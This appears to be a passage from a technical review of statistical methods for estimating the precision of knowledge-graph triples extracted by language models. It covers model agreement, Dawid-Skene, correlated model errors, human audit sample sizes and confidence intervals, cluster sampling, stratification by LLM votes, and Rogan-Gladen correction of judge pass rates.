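Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested the same idea with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. Each study had 48 fields, making 384 in all. Both models were fully correct on 315 fields, both were partly correct on 28, and both were incorrect on 15. In total, GPT-5.2 was incorrect on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, both would be incorrect on about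 one field (25 × 21 ÷ 384).

The paper does not give the number of fields on which the two models made the same mistake. If they did so on all 15 and all 28, the accuracy of agreed answers would be 315 ÷ 358, or 88%, which is the lowest it could be. The counts in the paper's table show at least one model fully correct on 339 fields, or 88.3%, which does not match the headline figure of 95.1%. Based on the table, a reviewer choosing between the two models' answers would have had no fully correct option on nearly one field in eight.

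### Inferring accuracy from agreement alone

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key. Its simplest case needs only three models and some algebra.

Suppose three judges each label a triple "supported" or "not supported", and each has the same accuracy on good triples as on bad ones. Two judges with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

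*A*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Now rescale each accuracy as *x* = 2*a* − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The equation becomes 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂. Three judges give three pairs, hence three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

*x*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, then *x*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. So *x*₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is 90% accurate. The other two come out at 80% and 70%. (The algebra would also allow all three to be worse than guessing, which one has to rule out by assumption.)

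The full Dawid-Skene model handles any number of labels and lets a judge be strict with one label and lenient with another. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, the calculation repeats two steps:

1. Given the current estimates of each model's error rates, compute the probability of each possible true label for every item.
2. Given those probabilities, re-estimate how often each model gives each label for each true label, and how common each label is.

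The steps can start from a majority vote and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The result is a probability for each item that gives more weight to the models that seem more accurate. In a simulation with 12 annotators, some good, some mediocre and two usually wrong, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that this method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote.

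Everything depends on the assumption that, once the true label is fixed, one model's error makes another's no more likely. Suppose A and B are near copies that make exactly the same mistakes, while C is a better model from elsewhere. A and B agree on everything, and each agrees with C on 74% of items. The formula then gives:

| Model | True accuracy | Inferred accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% |
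| B, with the same errors as A | 80% | 100% |
| C, with independent errors | 90% | 74% |

The method ranks the best model last. In a milder and more realistic case, three models are each 80% accurate and every pair is wrong together on 12% of items. Each pair then agrees on 84% of items, and the formula estimates each model's accuracy at 91%. Checking more items would not correct this estimate, because the agreement rate would stay at 84%.

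*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that the well-known extensions of Dawid-Skene, which add terms for the difficulty of an item or the competence of an annotator, keep a version of its independence assumption. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop it. Their model adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together, which can differ between good and bad items. They prove that in some cases a method that assumes independence keeps making errors no matter how many judges are added, even though each judge is better than chance. This happens because the judges are all wrong together on some items, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

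They tested it with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | With the pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

A gain of seven or eight points without any labels is impressive. But on the third task, which is the closest to checking triples, the best method was wrong on almost a third of the items. The gain also requires the extra terms to describe the dependence correctly. The votes alone can't fully confirm that, because when every judge accepts a triple, the votes are the same whether the judges are all right or all misled.

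Some human labels would settle that. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene with only two models and started the calculation from 400 human-labelled examples. Two models provide a single agreement rate, which is not enough to determine two unknown accuracies, so the results must depend heavily on the labels.

### How often different models make the same mistake

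The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option far more often than random picking would produce. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* has a similar result for three newer models on questions about images, with a chance level calculated by shuffling the items:

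| Models | Same wrong option when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 349 on the first leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| 71 on the second leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| 3 on questions about images | 64% to 74% | 26% to 27% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, these shared errors inflated the scores of most models less accurate than that one, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct.

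Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since two unrelated models may both choose a wrong option that is very tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. The remaining overlap was much smaller, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This correction helps to explain why models fail together, but a wrong triple that several models agree on can pass a vote whatever caused the agreement.

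The correlation between errors can be turned into a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth roughly

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, where independence predicts fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. At that level, a panel of four is worth about 1.8 votes. Both studies had models judge texts rather than extract facts, so the figure for extraction could well be different.

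Adding models may even reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Without an answer key, however, nobody would know which model was best.

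The shared error most relevant to triples may be filling a slot that should stay empty. *NepPlural* (2026) had models label the point of view in 300 Nepali comments about migration. Some models agreed with one another more than native speakers did, yet scored only 0.47 to 0.50 (out of 1) against the human labels, mainly because they assigned a point of view to 116 comments that had none. On the comments where the human annotators did see one, the same models scored 0.83 to 0.88. Three models that sometimes declined to answer recognised most of the comments with no point of view. An extraction prompt with a "not stated" option might reduce such false agreement, though *NepPlural* also found cases where all three of these models still supplied a label.

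Choosing models that differ somewhat reduces the errors they share. Tieman and Markou used a compression program, which detects shared patterns in how texts are put together, to compare the models' answers to open-ended prompts. Pairs with the least similar answers had about half as much excess overlap in their errors on the benchmarks as pairs with the most similar answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that frontier models shared fewer errors with smaller open models than models in either group shared with each other, although the panel with the most independent evidence did not always vote most accurately.

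Disagreement between models can help to identify errors even when their agreement is uninformative. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the probability that a second model assigned to the words of the first model's answer identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did, on tests of general knowledge, trivia and arithmetic. Using a second model also has an advantage over rerunning the first, which can give the same wrong answer however the prompt is reworded, as Zhang and Gondara found with questions about finance in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026). On the neuroimaging papers, having a person check every item without a unanimous answer would have caught most of the errors. The other 43 were in unanimous items, so a check could have found them only by including some of those items. The votes can also help to decide which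 items to include in a sample for human checking.

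## Human audit of a random sample

Votes among models can't reveal errors that all the models share, but people can find these errors by checking triples against the source text. A random sample of a few hundred triples is enough to estimate precision for a collection of millions, and a simple formula gives the likely size of the sampling error.

### How many triples to check

Suppose a share *p* of all the triples is correct, and someone checks *n* of them, chosen so that every triple has the same chance of selection. The share of correct triples will vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). In about 95% of samples it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. That distance is the margin of error, *e*, so the number of triples needed is

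*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*².

If precision is about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a random sample of 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 triples after rounding up. A margin of 3 points requires 385 triples.

| True precision | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 45 | 125 | 1,118 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 3,458 |
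| 75% | 289 | 801 | 7,203 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many triples. Since the auditor doesn't know the precision beforehand, they have to estimate it from a small pilot or use the bottom row of the table, which is the worst case.

The formula does not include the size of the collection. Strictly, checking *n* of *N* triples without repeats multiplies the margin by √((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1)). This factor is 0.99999 for 139 of the 8.9 million medical triples in *MedKGent*. For a collection of only 1,000 triples, it reduces the required sample from 139 to 122.

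In simulations, the number of triples an audit needed varied little with the size of the collection. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, repeatedly simulated audits of three collections that were each about 90% accurate, stopping each audit once the margin of error fell to 5 percentage points. The audits needed an average of 116 triples for a collection of 1,860, 132 for one of 3 million, and 131 for one of 101 million.

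### Why the usual interval fails near 100%

After the audit, *p* is still unknown, so the usual method puts the observed share, *p̂*, in its place. The result is the Wald interval:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*).

If all 30 triples in a sample are correct, the estimated precision *p̂* is 1 and the interval has zero width, as if the audit had proved that every triple in the collection was correct. But a collection with 90% precision will produce such a sample about 4% of the time. The interval can also extend past 100%. With 53 correct triples out of 55, its upper limit is 101%.

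The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of *p* that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation for that value of *p* rather than for *p̂*. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*p̂* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*).

When every triple in the sample is correct, the lower end of the interval simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84). For 30 correct out of 30, that is 30 ÷ 33.84, or about 89%. For 53 correct out of 55, the interval runs from 88% to 99%.

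The zero-width problem gets worse when auditors check triples in batches and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, because a first batch that happens to contain no errors ends the audit. Marchesin and Silvello simulated 1,000 such audits on each of two sets of human-labeled facts compiled in *KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016). One has 1,386 general facts from the graph YAGO2 and is 99.2% accurate. The other has 1,860 sports facts from the graph NELL and is 91.3% accurate. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of audits, but the Wald interval contained it in only 20% of audits for YAGO2 and 82% for NELL. The Wilson interval contained it in at least 95% for both.

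The 20% looks worse than it is. When accuracy is 99.2%, the first 30 facts are all correct in 79% of audits. The estimate in those audits is exactly 100%, which is only 0.8 points too high. On the NELL facts, the same estimate would be nearly nine points too high.

### The shortest Bayesian interval

The 95% in a Wald or Wilson interval describes how often the method works over many audits. Someone who runs a single audit usually wants to know how probable it is that the precision lies in the range just calculated. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, answer this with Bayesian statistics, in three steps:

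1. Choose a prior, which is a distribution over the possible values of the precision before any checking. They use the Beta family, whose two parameters *a* and *b* act like counts of correct and incorrect triples. Beta(1, 1) makes every value equally likely.
2. Check *n* triples and find *c* correct. The updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(*a* + *c*, *b* + *n* − *c*).
3. Report the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

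With a Beta(1, 1) prior and 30 correct triples out of 30, the posterior is Beta(31, 1), so the probability that the precision is below *x* is *x*³¹. The 95% interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end runs from 88.8% to 99.9%, so it excludes 100%, the most probable value. The shortest 95% interval leaves out 5% at the lower end only and runs from 90.8% to 100%.

Different priors give the shortest interval at different levels of accuracy. The method therefore tries three, Beta(⅓, ⅓), Beta(½, ½) and Beta(1, 1), and reports whichever interval is shortest. These are the average numbers of triples that simulated audits needed for a margin of 5 points:

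| Collection | True accuracy | Wald | Wilson | Shortest Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 99% | 33 | 41 | 32 |
| NELL | 91% | 103 | 114 | 96 |
| Synthetic, 101 million triples | 90% | 122 | 131 | 114 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 188 | 190 | 182 |
| FactBench | 54% | 382 | 378 | 378 |

The saving over Wilson is largest near 100%. It reached 47% of the annotation cost on YAGO when the researchers required 99% intervals.

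However, the paper reports how much labour the method saves, not how often its intervals contained the true accuracy. When all 30 checked facts are correct, the lower end of the interval is 95.2%, 93.8% or 90.8%, depending on which of the three priors is used, and the method would report 95.2% because that interval is the shortest. That figure depends heavily on its prior, Beta(⅓, ⅓), which before any checking gives a 12% probability to accuracies above 99%, compared with 1% under Beta(1, 1). About 7% of audits of the NELL facts begin with 30 correct, and an interval from 95.2% to 100% would exclude the true accuracy of 91.3%. The Wilson interval or the plain Beta(1, 1) prior seems safer for anyone who needs a cautious lower limit.

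A prior can also include earlier results. In audits of DBpedia that checked several triples per entity, priors based on two similar graphs with accuracies of 80% and 90% cut the average sample from 222 triples to 63. But the prior Beta(80, 20) counts as much as 100 triples already checked, so the smaller sample is reliable only if the earlier graphs resemble the new one. Marchesin and Silvello warn that a poor prior can give misleading results.

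### Checking several triples per entity

The number of triples isn't the whole cost. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, give the example of a triple about Michael Jordan. Before checking his birthplace, an annotator has to work out whether he is the basketball player or the computer scientist. A second triple about the same man takes less time. Their cost model is

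cost = (number of entities × 45 seconds) + (number of triples × 25 seconds).

A simple random sample from a large graph rarely includes the same entity twice, so checking 139 triples takes 139 × 70 seconds, or 2.7 hours. Checking 140 triples takes only 1.3 hours if they come from 28 entities, with five triples from each.

The design that exploits this is two-stage weighted cluster sampling. A cluster is the set of all triples with the same subject.

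1. Draw *n* entities at random, each with a probability proportional to its number of triples. The same entity can come up more than once.
2. For each one, check up to *m* randomly chosen triples, usually three to five.
3. Calculate the share of correct triples for each entity, and average the *n* shares.

The plain average is right because each entity's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of triples. Suppose one entity has 90 triples, of which 90% are correct, and another has 10, of which 50% are correct. Overall, 86 of the 100 triples are correct. If the first entity is drawn 90% of the time, the expected average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. If the two were drawn equally often, it would be 70%.

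The drawback is that triples about one entity tend to be right or wrong together, for example because the extractor confused two people with the same name. Five such triples carry less information than five unrelated ones. If ρ is the correlation between triples in the same cluster, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the audit needs 195 triples from 39 entities. Checking them takes 1.8 hours, which is still less than the simple random sample takes. Under these time estimates, the advantage disappears when ρ exceeds about 0.26.

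In the simulations by Marchesin and Silvello, clustering raised the average sample for DBpedia from 182 triples to 222 but cut the time from 3.45 hours to 2.55. For the synthetic graph of 101 million triples with 90% accuracy, it cut the time from 2.2 hours to 1.0.

Gao and colleagues count a triple as correct if it is true in the world, so their annotators search several sources about an entity. When annotators instead check whether a text supports a triple, the slow part is reading the passage, so grouping triples by passage or document makes more sense. The same estimator works for any grouping that puts each triple in exactly one cluster.

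The drug-leaflet audit by Sengupta and colleagues was a kind of cluster sample, since it covered every triple from 100 random leaflets. If its 3,549 triples had been a simple random sample, the margin around 96.6% would be 0.6 points. With about 35 triples per leaflet and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same leaflet, the margin would be 1.3 points. That is still very good, but ignoring the clusters would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

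### An audit of entity links in GutBrainIE

Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, applied cluster sampling to GutBrainIE, the collection of abstracts about gut bacteria and the brain whose relations experts agreed on only loosely. The audit checked entity links, not relations. A matching program had produced 11,184 links from terms in the abstracts to entries in a medical vocabulary. Each link can be written as a triple of the term, *has concept* and the entry. The experts marked a link as wrong if the entry was wrong or needlessly general.

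The researchers divided the links into five groups by type of entity, such as "chemicals and genes". Within each group, all the links for the same term formed a cluster. Their program repeatedly picked a group, then a term, then up to five links for that term. It was more likely to pick larger groups and more common terms. The experts stopped when the overall margin of error fell below 5 percentage points. By then they had checked 2,749 links, and the estimated accuracy was 91.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

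Clustering made checking faster. A link took an average of 13 seconds to check when the previous link had the same term and 25 seconds when it did not. The whole audit took 13.3 hours, and the researchers estimate that the same links in random order would have taken 18.7 hours, so clustering saved 29% of the time.

But that comparison keeps the number of links fixed. By the sample-size formula, a simple random sample of about 120 links would have given a margin of error of 5 points at this accuracy, and checking them at 25 seconds each would take 50 minutes. Correlation within clusters can't explain the difference, because with at most five links per term the design effect is at most five, which would raise the sample to only about 600 links.

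The published margins seem too wide. For diseases and findings, the accuracy is 88.3%, averaged over 366 terms. Even if each term's links were all right or all wrong, the paper's formula would give a margin of 3.3 points, but the paper reports 9.3. The experts could probably have stopped checking much earlier. The program also never drew a term more than once, but the proof that the average is unbiased assumes that common terms can be drawn repeatedly. Common terms therefore got too little weight, though it is hard to tell how much this changed the 91.5%.

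### Deciding whether a collection is good enough

When the only question is whether to accept a batch of triples or send it back, the user can apply acceptance sampling, which Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. The user sets four numbers: an acceptable error rate, a higher unacceptable one, and the tolerable risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. These determine how many items to check and how many errors to allow.

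Suppose a batch with 2% errors should pass at least 95% of the time, and a batch with 5% errors at most 10% of the time. For a large batch, checking 306 triples and allowing up to 10 errors meets both conditions:

| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 95% |
| 3% | 69% |
| 4% | 32% |
| 5% | 10% |

Between 2% and 5%, the outcome is largely a matter of luck. Anyone who would be unhappy with 3% errors needs a stricter plan.

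An audit needs fewer checks if the auditor checks triples one at a time and stops once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two datasets with known errors, treating an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. For a dataset with errors in 6.4% of sentences, a fixed sample needed 585 checks, while checking one at a time needed 92 on average. For film reviews with an error rate of 2.0%, between the two limits, the numbers were 682 and 462. Estimating either error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 800 checks. However, a pass or fail gives only a rough idea of the error rate.

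### Mistakes and disagreements among annotators

These margins account only for sampling error and assume that the human labels are right. Suppose an annotator wrongly rejects 2% of correct triples and overlooks 20% of incorrect ones. If 1% of the triples are wrong, the annotator will mark 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 80% = 2.8% as wrong, nearly three times the true rate. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 2.8% more precise. Annotator mistakes affect the estimate more when a collection has fewer incorrect triples.

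Projects often have three to five people check each fact and combine their labels, which multiplies the cost. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. But people tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous triples, just as models do. Klie and colleagues note that widely used datasets contain many errors despite high agreement among their annotators. At least three laypeople labelled each DBpedia fact, and the researchers gave more weight to labels from those who did better on a separate set supervised by experts.

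Written rules for borderline cases may help more than extra annotators. In the drug-leaflet audit, precision is 96.6% if partly correct triples count as wrong and 99.0% if they count as right, a difference larger than any plausible sampling error. The auditors also need to decide in advance whether they are checking that the source text supports each triple or that the triple is true. If they are checking support, they need to look at the source text.

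### Rare relations and the overall average

High overall precision can hide a relation that the model often extracts incorrectly. If a relation makes up 1% of the triples and half of its triples are wrong, it lowers overall precision by only half a percentage point. A random sample of 385 triples would contain about four from that relation, too few for an auditor to notice the problem.

Ojha and Talukdar argue that accuracy for each relation is worth knowing because it shows builders what to fix and helps question-answering systems choose between graphs. But each relation needs nearly as large a sample as a whole graph does. At 90% precision and a margin of 5 points, with 70 seconds per triple, the work is as follows:

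| Estimates wanted | Triples | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole graph | 139 | 2.7 |
| One for each of 12 relations, as in *MedKGent* | 1,668 | 32 |
| One for each of 96 relations, as in DocRED | 13,344 | 259 |

A relation with a precision near 50% would need 385 triples rather than 139. If each of 12 separate 95% intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, there is also a 46% chance that at least one does.

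An auditor who samples each relation separately can estimate overall precision by weighting each relation's precision by its share of the triples in the graph. A plain average would give rare relations too much influence. The same method works if triples are grouped in other ways, such as by level of agreement between models.

For a rare relation, a lower limit on precision may be enough. If the true precision were 95%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 triples would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So finding none is fairly strong evidence that the precision is above 95%.

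Ojha and Talukdar tried to reduce the manual work by inferring some labels from others. If a person confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, a program can infer that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a team. In their small example, three human checks were enough to label all eight facts correctly. However, the method assumes its inference rules are true, and Marchesin and Silvello object that a wrong inference can spread to other facts and bias the estimate by an unknown amount.

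### Sampling before or after filtering

A random sample describes only the set it came from. In the earlier example where a judge filtered the *MedKGent* triples, an audit of those that passed would correctly estimate their precision at 95%. That figure would overstate the extractor's precision, which was 86%, and the audit would not reveal that the filter had discarded some good triples. Like any audit of output, it would also miss facts that the extractor never returned.

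To learn about both the extractor and the filter, the auditor can sample the rejected triples too. In this example, the judge kept 86% of the triples. If 95% of the kept triples and 31% of the rejected ones are correct, the extractor's precision is 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 31%, or 86%. Checking only triples that a program has flagged as suspicious is a good way to find errors to fix, but as Klie and colleagues note, it gives a biased estimate of how common errors are.

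An estimate also becomes outdated when the collection grows. Gao and colleagues keep the old labels, sample the new triples separately and average the two accuracy estimates, weighted by the number of triples. If a million old triples are 90% correct and 200,000 new ones are 80% correct, the enlarged collection is 88.3% correct. In their tests, reusing labels reduced the work of a new audit by up to 80%. This method works when new documents are added, but if someone changes the prompt or the model and extracts everything again, the old labels may describe triples that are no longer in the collection.

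## Correcting model verdicts with a small human sample

An audit uses only the triples that people check, but a model can cheaply judge a whole collection. The model's verdicts are biased, but combining them with a small number of more trustworthy human labels can give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, if the judge is good enough and people label the right sample.

### How far off the raw verdicts can be

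Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, had four open models mark facts as correct or incorrect. The models answered from memory, without a source text, so they judged whether a fact was true and not whether a document supported it. These are the shares of facts that each model accepted:

| Collection | True accuracy | Command R | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo |
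|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 91% | 84% | 78% | 88% | 68% |
| DBpedia | 85% | 57% | 47% | 72% | 48% |
| FactBench | 28% | 35% | 24% | 36% | 18% |

The paper's headline figure, that such estimates can be off by up to 45%, comes from DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia. It is a relative error, since 47% is 38 percentage points below 85%, and 38 is 45% of 85. Llama's 88% for NELL looks much better because its two kinds of error partly cancelled. It accepted 57% of the wrong facts in that collection and rejected 9% of the right ones. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, did little better than the open models.

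Giving the models something to read helps on some collections. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o mini, on 13,530 facts. The models judged each fact from memory and then again with passages from a web search. The researchers removed pages from the graphs' own sources, such as Wikipedia, to avoid checking a fact against its origin. These are the ranges of F1 scores for identifying false facts:

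| Collection | Share of facts that are true | From memory | With web passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.20 to 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The false facts in FactBench come from a program that altered true ones, and they seem easier to spot than the mistakes that occur naturally in DBpedia.

Much of the reason for the low YAGO scores is that only about 11 of the dataset's 1,386 facts are false. A judge that caught nine of them and wrongly rejected just 5% of the true facts would have an F1 of only 0.20 on false facts. The models did far worse. A score of 0.02 is about what a program would get by rejecting half the facts at random. Shami and colleagues attribute the scores to a bias towards accepting facts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini must have rejected about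 two thirds of the true facts to score 0.48 on them from memory.

A majority vote of the four open models did not consistently beat the best single model. All five models were small or cheap and date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would surely do better. But because so few of the facts are false, any judge's rejections would still be hard to trust.

### Using the verdicts to plan the sample

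Marchesin and colleagues found a use for verdicts that are too poor to serve as estimates. They group entities by how much the models trust them, and people then check some triples from every group. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each of the four models votes 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) on every triple, and a program averages the votes. A triple that three models accept scores 0.75.
2. The program averages these scores over all the triples with the same subject, which gives a score for each entity.
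3. It sorts the entities by score into at most ten groups, called strata, with finer divisions where many entities have similar scores. If every entity in a stratum has the same score, the program merges it with its nearest neighbour.
4. People label a first batch of triples from every stratum. After that, the program keeps choosing strata at random, in proportion to their numbers of triples, and people label up to three triples about one entity each time.
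5. The estimate is the accuracy that people found in each stratum, weighted by that stratum's share of all the triples. The audit stops when the margin of error is 5 points or less.

Suppose that 80% of the triples are about entities that the models mostly accept, and 99% of those triples are correct. The other 20% are about entities that the models doubt, and 60% of those triples are correct. Overall precision is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%. The variance of a single label is 0.912 × 0.088 = 0.080, so a simple random sample would need 124 triples for a margin of error of 5 points. If people sample each stratum in proportion to its size, only the variance within strata contributes to the error. That variance is 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.056, so 86 triples are enough.

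If the models' votes were useless, both strata would be 91.2% correct and the audit would still need 124 triples. The estimate would be right on average even then, because the votes only determine which stratum a triple belongs to. People judge how accurate each stratum is, and the strata are weighted by the number of triples they contain.

The researchers tested this by replacing the votes with coin flips. They also tried strata based on the true accuracy of each entity, which nobody would know in practice but which shows the best possible result. These are the average numbers of triples that people had to label:

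| Strata based on | NELL | DBpedia | FactBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | 116 | 224 | 252 |
| Coin flips | 109 | 222 | 252 |
| Number of triples per entity | 106 | 218 | 231 |
| Votes of four models | 54 | 195 | 200 |
| True accuracy | 42 | 46 | 102 |

Stratifying entities by the models' votes reduced the hours of work by between 11% (on DBpedia, compared with strata based on the number of triples) and 54% (on NELL, compared with no strata). The savings differed because the votes predicted accuracy better on NELL, where the strata explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between entities. They explained only 6% on DBpedia, where the models had less knowledge.

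The estimates in these simulations averaged 92% for NELL and 87% for DBpedia, one or two points too high. The cause is probably the stopping rule rather than the votes. As in the simulated audits described earlier, stopping once the interval is narrow enough favours samples with few errors, so the method is strictly unbiased only if people fix the number of labels in advance.

Running four models on every triple in a graph of 20 million would cost more than it saved. The researchers instead had the models vote on 50,000 triples (0.25%) and trained small classifiers on those votes to predict the votes for the rest. The models' votes cost $34 per graph. The savings here were smaller, at 8% to 15% of the labelling time on three versions of YAGO with artificial errors.

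A judge that reads the source text should produce better strata than a model answering from memory, though Marchesin and colleagues did not test such a judge. In the earlier example based on the medical abstracts, 95% of the triples the judge accepted were correct, compared with 31% of those it rejected. Splitting the triples into two strata by the judge's verdict would reduce the sample needed for a 5-point margin of error from about 185 triples to about 110.

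### Correcting the pass rate for known error rates

Stratification uses a judge model's verdicts before people label anything. If the judge has already checked the collection, researchers can correct the pass rate afterwards. Lee and colleagues do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests.

Let θ be the true precision, *s* the share of correct triples that the judge accepts, and *c* the share of wrong triples that it rejects. As in the first example of a judge used as a filter, the expected pass rate is

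*p* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 92% of all triples and 97% of correct ones, but rejects only 40% of wrong ones. The true precision is (0.92 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.32 ÷ 0.37, or about 86%.

The denominator is the gap between how often the judge accepts a correct triple (97%) and how often it accepts a wrong one (60%). When the gap is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the error rates. This is a serious problem for a good extractor, because a random sample of its output contains few wrong triples from which to estimate *c*. About 74 labels would typically include ten wrong triples in this example. If the judge really rejects 40% of wrong triples, it will reject four of the ten on average, but other results are common:

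| Rejected, out of 10 wrong triples | Estimated precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 6 | 91% |

The chance of getting a number other than four is 75%. If the judge rejected none of the ten, the formula would give 267%.

The correction also fails when the judge accepts everything. With the same error rates, a pass rate of 100% gives a corrected estimate of 108%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a real batch in which a judge reported no errors. It concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true error rate in that situation without independent human data.

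Judges may catch artificial errors, such as those made by swapping the objects of correct triples, more easily than natural ones. In the tests from memory, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 94% of the program-generated false facts in FactBench but only 65% of the natural errors in NELL. If tests on artificial errors suggested that the judge above rejects 80% of wrong triples when it really rejects 40%, the estimate would be 94% instead of 86%.

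Another easy mistake is to put the wrong percentages into the formula. *GRID* (2026), which extracts triples from security reports, compared a judge with human reviewers on 191 triples. The reviewers found that 87.6% of the triples the judge accepted were correct, as were 27.9% of those it rejected. These are shares of the triples that received each verdict, whereas *s* is the share of correct triples that the judge accepts and *c* is the share of incorrect triples that it rejects. If the judge accepted 90% of a collection and the *GRID* rates held there, precision would be 0.9 × 87.6% + 0.1 × 27.9%, or 82%. Using 87.6% as *s* and 72.1% (the share of rejected triples that were incorrect) as *c* would give an impossible 104%.

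The correction is much safer when the judge recognises both classes well and people have labelled many examples of each. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it called 61 of the 70 similar pairs similar, but only 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones, a gap of 84 percentage points. The study then corrected the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both error rates, as they always should when this formula is used.

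### Adding the average difference

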